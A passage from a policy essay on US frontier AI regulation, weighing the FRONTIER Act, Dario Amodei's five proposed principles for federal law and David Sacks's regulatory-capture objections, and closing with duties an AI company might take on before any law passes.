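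The US government has relied on voluntary measures. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes an executive order that invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. In September, the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require independent audits and incident reports. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, it would also set a uniform national standard to prevent conflicting state rules. Whether that helps the farmer depends on how strict the standard is. A strong one would cover companies in every state, but a weak one could replace stricter state laws and stop other states from passing them.

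### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026) describes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access.

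The other two principles concern speed. A waiting period would stop companies from immediately using a much stronger model to build the next one, and the law would moderate how fast the whole industry advances. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the suggested wait is 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. The FRONTIER Act instead sets a uniform standard.

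David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen quote his main argument, which is that complying would bring "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would crush companies making small custom models. If complying cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million.

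In October Sacks had made a similar complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks is right that a fixed threshold catches more companies over time. If a training run of that size costs $40 million today and the price halves every two years, it will cost $5 million in six years, which many startups could afford.

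Lawmakers could solve that problem by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as California does for its main duties. An exemption would help startups but wouldn't protect the farmer, since a small company's model could kill her just as easily. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customize.

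Some critics on the left also allege regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. That's a good reason for Congress to get its advice elsewhere. But a company trying to avoid competition wouldn't obviously want a government that could stop it from training its own next model. The details of the regulation would matter more than the motive, especially who licenses the testers and who decides which risks are unacceptable.

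Any such law is some way off. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

### What a company owes in the meantime

In another reply to the September calls for a slowdown, Sacks asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Companies generally don't need permission, although Trump's threat of legal action that month made slowing down riskier. Stanton quotes Amodei's answer that a single company that doesn't slow down could endanger everyone, however careful the others are.

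That answer explains why the industry needs a law, but each company still has its own duties. The restaurant owner may not tip hot oil onto passers-by, even if the council hasn't banned it or the restaurant next door does it too. But an AI company that stopped alone might not make the farmer safer if a less careful rival then took the lead. This could be true, though a company that wanted to keep going would make the same argument.

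Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz reports that it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. That wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei suggests for the law. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing, the company won't pace the frontier on its own, and its core business plan depends on using AI to build better AI.

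A company may have a fair reason not to take on all the burdens of a good law before its rivals do, but several duties would put it at little disadvantage. It can report dangerous incidents to foreign governments as well as its own, so that the farmer's government at least finds out. It can refrain from lobbying for weaker rules, since anyone who says that governments should weigh the public's interests shouldn't also prevent them from doing so. It can publish the highest chance of catastrophe it is willing to impose. And if it thinks the law should require a 60-day wait but waits only 14 days itself, it can explain why, and what its rivals would have to do before it waited the full 60.
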